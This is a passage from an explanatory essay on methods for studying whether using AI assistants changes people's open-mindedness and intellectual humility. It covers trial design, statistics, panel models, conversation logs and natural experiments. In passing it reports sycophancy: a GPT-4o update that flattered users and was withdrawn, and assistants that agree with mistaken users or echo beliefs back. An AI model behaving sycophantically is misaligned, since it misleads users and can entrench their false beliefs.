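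Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including questions and instructions aimed at AI. They saw no participants using agents that can operate a browser, but a nine-month trial has to allow for new tools. The safest option is to have participants, or at least a random subsample of them, do the argument task on a video call or in a supervised room.

Excluding participants suspected of using AI to write their answers could also bias the results. After six months of conversation, some people may write more like their assistant, and a text detector could wrongly flag them. Removing them would cause attrition in one group only. Screening people before random assignment is safer, as is reporting the results with and without the suspicious responses.

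### New models and news

If a developer updates the assistant halfway through the trial, the AI group receives two treatments. Suppose the first version would raise humility by 0.10 over six months, and a second, more agreeable version would lower it by the same amount. After three months of each, the effects might cancel out, and researchers could conclude that AI has no effect even though each version has one.

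Comparing people before and after the update wouldn't reliably isolate the effect of the new version, because other things change too. In the conspiracy experiments, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points with GPT-4 and by 14.6 with GPT-5.2. The newer model may be more persuasive, but Costello and colleagues had also changed how they recruited people and how they worded the statements of belief.

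Keeping one version of the assistant throughout the trial prevents updates from affecting the results, but that version may be out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers who can't fix the version should start participants at different times, so that an update reaches some people in their first month and others in their fifth. They should also send the assistant the same set of test questions each week and record how often it agrees with a mistaken user. This could reveal changes the developer hadn't announced.

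A news event during the trial is a less serious problem if it affects all groups equally. An ugly election campaign might make everyone more hostile to opposing views, but the difference between the AI and search groups would remain.

Events can also affect the groups differently. If a major study of plastics bans came out in April, people using search would find it, but answers from a fixed model without web access wouldn't reflect it. The search group might then look more open-minded because it had better evidence. A scandal about the assistant's developer could make people in the AI group doubt the assistant's answers. Starting people at different times helps here too, if researchers randomize them within each starting week. They should also give the assistant and the search engine access to the same recent sources.

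### Thirty chances to find something

The protocol compares three pairs of groups on five main outcomes at two times, which makes 30 tests, one of them primary. If AI had no effect on any outcome, the other 29 tests would still produce about 1.5 statistically significant results on average (29 × 0.05). Someone could then publicize one of these as evidence that AI makes people more open-minded according to their friends, or less open-minded three months later.

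The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy for multiple comparisons, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 29 needs a *p*-value below 0.0017. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 ÷ 29, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 28, and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. Retrospective pre-tests add more comparisons, which makes the problem worse, and Nimon and Allen note that studies using them often make no correction.

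Comparing subgroups multiplies the number of tests again. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues found that the AI conversation lowered women's belief in conspiracy theories by 8.3 points more than men's (*p* = 0.003). They examined about a dozen characteristics, and this result would have survived even a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at about 0.004 for 12 tests. But the difference did not appear in their first experiment or in either of the two they had published in 2024. A surprising subgroup result from a six-month trial would also need to be checked against other experiments, and few teams could afford to run the trial again. Researchers could instead split the participants at random beforehand, search for patterns in one half, and test only those patterns in the other half.

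## What can be learned from ordinary use without random assignment?

A six-month trial with 3,900 people would be slow and expensive, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI outside any study. Researchers could survey these people, follow them for years, study their conversations, or watch what happens when an assistant suddenly changes. The main difficulty is that people like Ruth choose how much to use AI.

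### Who takes to AI?

The simplest study would compare the humility scores of heavy and light users. That comparison would mislead if humbler people took to AI more readily, and early evidence suggests they did. Progress Focused's *Intellectual humility and acceptance of AI* (2023) describes four studies by Li, with 943 participants in total. Among 243 Chinese students, the humbler ones were more accepting of ChatGPT and less afraid of it. In another Chinese sample of 250, humbler people were more likely to choose texts that ChatGPT had written. In an experiment with 225 adults, people in a high-humility condition had more positive attitudes towards using ChatGPT in advertising, which suggests that humility can affect attitudes to AI, not just the reverse. The last study, also with 225 people, suggested that openness to experience is part of the explanation.

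Li did this research when ChatGPT was new, and welcoming a new tool may be a sign of openness. Now that AI is common, personality probably has more influence on how much people use it and what they use it for. Heavy users may include people who would rather not think as well as curious people. In *From cognitive need to problematic use*, Kong, Dong and colleagues surveyed 452 university students twice to test whether those who get less enjoyment from thinking are more prone to problematic AI use, and whether this is partly because they use AI to avoid things.

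Even a slight tilt matters. Suppose AI has no effect on humility, but 53% of heavy users and only 47% of light users come from the humbler half of the population. On a bell curve, people in the humbler half average 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, and the others average 0.8 below it. Heavy users will then average

0.53 × 0.8 − 0.47 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05

standard deviations above the middle, and light users 0.05 below it. That gap of 0.10 is as large as the smallest difference that the trial protocol treats as important.

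Asking people whether AI has changed them wouldn't solve the problem. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes that repeated use may gradually change what people accept as adequate evidence, probably without their noticing. The paper, which offers a framework but no data, adds that such habits could spread to people who don't use AI. If Ruth's confident claims led her brother to check evidence less carefully too, comparing the two of them would understate the effect.

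### When participants choose their own dose

Random assignment can't isolate the effects of anything participants still choose for themselves. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to chatbots that used text or voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages over four weeks, about 11 per person per day. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end.

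Loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule this out, because someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more in the third and still been lonely in the fourth. People also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, which makes a large effect less plausible.

The lack of a difference between conditions doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either, since every participant had a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This makes it more likely that much of the link in the trial by Fang and colleagues came from differences between people who chose to use the chatbot heavily and those who didn't, although the two trials had different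 participants and chatbots.

A study of open-mindedness could have the same problem. If the heaviest users became less humble over six months, the assistant might have made them surer of themselves, or people who were already becoming surer of themselves might have sought out an assistant that agreed with them.

### Following the same people over time

In a *panel study*, researchers survey the same people repeatedly. Suppose they do this in January and June, and heavy AI users score 0.30 standard deviations higher on humility than light users both times, with AI having no effect. The traditional method, a *cross-lagged panel model*, compares heavy and light users who had the same score in January, which can make it look as if AI had an effect.

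Take a heavy user and a light user who both scored exactly average in January. Heavy users usually score above average, so this one probably scored lower than usual that day, while the light user probably scored higher than usual. By June, both have drifted back towards their usual levels. If people's January and June scores correlate at 0.75 within each group, the heavy user will on average score

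(1 − 0.75) × 0.30 = 0.075

standard deviations higher than the light user, and the model will credit this to AI. In a randomized trial, the groups start with the same average, so the drift cancels out. That is why adjusting for baseline scores is safe in a trial but not here.

Comparing how much each group *changed* gives the right answer in this example, since neither did. It removes the influence of anything that stays constant about a person. But two surveys give only one change per person. If Ruth went from four conversations a week to ten between January and June while her humility fell, researchers couldn't tell which change came first.

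With at least three surveys, they can use a *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) proposed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*. It splits each person's score into three parts:

score = group average + the person's usual distance from it + deviation on this occasion.

It does the same for AI use. As Usami (2022) explains in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, it then predicts each deviation from the previous ones. For humility,

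deviation now = *b* × last deviation in humility + *c* × last deviation in AI use + an unexplained part.

Suppose Ruth's usual humility score is 4.0 and she usually has four conversations a week. In May she scores 4.1 and is having ten. If *b* is 0.2 and *c* is −0.01 per weekly conversation, her expected score in September is

4.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 6 = 3.96.

The model estimates *c* by comparing people with their own usual levels, so it doesn't matter that people like Ruth may be both humbler and keener on AI than others. Comparing people with each other can give a different result. In Usami's example, people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks than people who don't, but a bout of intense exercise can trigger one.

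This approach still needs several assumptions, most obviously that nothing else that changes over time affects both AI use and humility. If Ruth started a stressful job in May, it might make her use AI more and become more defensive. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* warns that the model can't account for such changes, so it can produce spurious findings, just as the older model can.

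Stable differences between people must also have the same influence throughout the study, as *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* points out. The influence of education might change if graduates' employers gave them AI tools halfway through. The model also assumes that people's usual levels are unrelated to their deviations from those levels. This assumption would fail if humble people increased their AI use faster than everyone else, because their use would be below their own average early in the study and above it later.

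Finally, researchers have to choose a sensible gap between surveys. If AI affects humility for only a week, surveys four months apart will miss it.

Noise is also a practical problem. The limitations-owning humility scale has a five-month retest correlation of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.87, which suggests that about 75% of the variation in scores is stable, 12% is real change and 13% is noise. So about half of what the model would treat as change within a person would be noise. This would make *c* less precise and make any effect of humility on later AI use look only about half as strong as it is. The estimates can also become unstable with small samples and fewer than four surveys, according to *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*.

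Readers should check which model a study used. Usami cites a review of 270 articles in which more than 90% of the models for this kind of question were of the older type, the cross-lagged panel model. Some researchers still defend that model, but *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* argues against it.

### What panel studies have found

No published panel study seems to measure AI use alongside AOT, intellectual humility or the disposition to think critically. *Three-wave cross-lagged model on the correlations between critical thinking skills* comes closest. In it, 204 people took a critical thinking test, answered a questionnaire about directing their own learning, and did a writing task. The study examined how these were related to AI-assisted writing. But a skills test measures people's capacity to think critically, not their disposition to do so.

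*Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026) comes closer to measuring disposition. It models how students' trust in AI and routine use of it relate to reflection, the need for understanding and critical thinking in science and technology courses. But nobody assigned how much the students used AI, so any link between heavier use and less reflection could arise because students who dislike reflecting rely on AI more, even if AI doesn't make them reflect less.

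Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn used a larger panel to study loneliness. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for social purposes in any four-month period.

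When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness four months later, and vice versa. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected. Whether chatbots appeared harmful depended on the measure, and findings about open-mindedness could depend on the choice of humility scale in the same way.

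Researchers can clearly measure intellectual humility in the same people over time. According to PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health*, researchers surveyed 2,526 students at 14 American colleges and universities four times over two years, and examined both differences between students and changes within each student. They were studying mental health, but adding a few questions about AI use to each survey would have produced the missing study of how AI use and humility change together.

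### What conversation logs can show

Conversation logs directly record how much people use AI and what for, whereas surveys depend on people remembering. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, wanted to test whether AI and its users form a feedback loop, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and so entrench them. They analysed a public collection of about 838,000 conversations, held over a year by 167,062 users of a site that gave access to OpenAI's models.

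They first worked out mathematically when this could happen. In their model, each user collects evidence and consults an AI, which forms its view from what users believe. Users mistake the AI's view for independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. With 100 users, the whole group becomes confident in a false belief if the AI and the users each give the other's view more than a tenth of the weight they give their own. A population could therefore get stuck on a false belief without anyone's disposition getting worse, as in Batista and Griffiths' model of sycophancy.

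Qiu and colleagues couldn't observe beliefs in the logs, so they measured the diversity of the concepts in people's messages. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects branching into specific ideas. For any two concepts, they found the smallest branch that contained both. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *B* is the number in that branch, then

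diversity = 1 − log(average of *T* ÷ *B*) ÷ log *T*.

In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if every pair of concepts people mention shares only the trunk, 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 0 if people mention only one concept. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The researchers looked at the trend over the year and checked whether it bent downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend would suggest that the new version caused it.

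| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in moral, political and religious concepts | Fell | Rose |
| Trend in all concepts | Fell | Fell |
| Moral, political and religious concepts after a version switch | Bent downwards (one switch) | Bent downwards (two switches) |

The bends are the more interesting result, but the one at the later GPT-3.5 switch depended on the measure of diversity. On one measure, the trend bent slightly upwards. New versions may also attract different users, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six versions of this analysis linked the switches to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

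Even a clear drop in the diversity of topics wouldn't mean that people had become less open-minded. Suppose Ruth spends a month asking only about plastics, and tests every argument for a ban against the best objection she can find. Her messages would be much less diverse than those of someone who asks about abortion, gun control and religion, but requests only arguments that support their existing views. Diversity across a population can also fall just because an election gets many people asking about the same thing.

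Logs could provide better measures, such as how often people ask for the strongest case against their view, or what they write after the assistant corrects them. Text classifiers can help measure these, although they tend to detect phrasing more than reasoning. But Ruth might stop asking for objections without becoming less open-minded, because her assistant had started offering them unprompted or because she now found them in the newspaper. Researchers would need her permission to combine her logs with surveys and tasks that she did without the assistant.

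### When an assistant changes or disappears

Sometimes an event changes people's exposure to AI for reasons unrelated to how open-minded they are. In such a *natural experiment*, researchers can compare how much open-mindedness changed among people the event affected and among people it didn't. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. To judge whether that is plausible, researchers need at least two measurements of each group from before the event.

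| Event | Useful comparison | Data needed from before the event |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users and users of other assistants | Weekly scores for certainty and humility, and records of each person's use |
| Outage | The same people on days with and without the assistant | Several weeks of daily reports on how they handled disagreements |
| New York school ban, September 2026 | Grades inside and outside the ban, in New York and elsewhere | At least two surveys of the same grades in each place, and AI use at home and at school |
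| Los Angeles school ban, September 2026 | Students in Los Angeles and in similar districts without a ban | The same, for each district |

The GPT-4o update is the most relevant of these events, but OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days, in which someone with Ruth's habits would have had only about two conversations. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, twelve conversations with a sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on humility, so two would hardly have changed anyone's disposition. Two conversations could still have affected how certain people were or how willing they were to apologise. The withdrawal would have provided a second test, since a temporary effect should have faded once the old version returned. But many users probably learned from the news that ChatGPT had been flattering them, which may have made them warier of it.

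Simulations can't replace the missing data. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulated classrooms of 20 students who could take their worries to a chatbot. Simulated students with an affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant than those with no chatbot. But the program raised students' self-reliance whenever they handled a worry without AI, so the result was partly built into the rules. The researchers say their figures don't measure effects on people.

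Most outages last only hours, so they could show how people think on a day without AI but not whether their habits have changed. Outages also don't happen at random. If heavy demand during a major news event caused one, the news itself might affect how people argued that day. The site that Qiu and colleagues studied had a longer gap, with no GPT-4 data from July to November, but its users could still talk to GPT-3.5 or go elsewhere, and nobody had measured their humility beforehand.

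The school bans last much longer. *Education Week* reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. New York's eighth-graders are under the ban, but its ninth-graders are not. Ninth-graders have also just started high school, which may change them in other ways, so researchers would need to make the same comparison in cities without a ban. If eighth-graders gained 0.06 standard deviations more in humility than ninth-graders in New York, but only 0.02 more elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban would be 0.04 standard deviations.

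That would be the effect of a school rule, not of giving up AI, because students can still use it at home. The estimate would also be reliable only if nothing else changed in New York's middle schools that year. If the city introduced a new civics course for eighth-graders, surveying more of its students wouldn't separate the effect of the course from that of the ban. Los Angeles is harder to study because no grade is exempt, so the study would need comparison districts that would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers would also have to check that humility questionnaires designed for adults work with children.

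Researchers can no longer collect baseline data from before these bans began, but they can still collect it before the bans end. They could survey students in both cities and in comparison districts now, and repeat the surveys every term until one of the bans is lifted.
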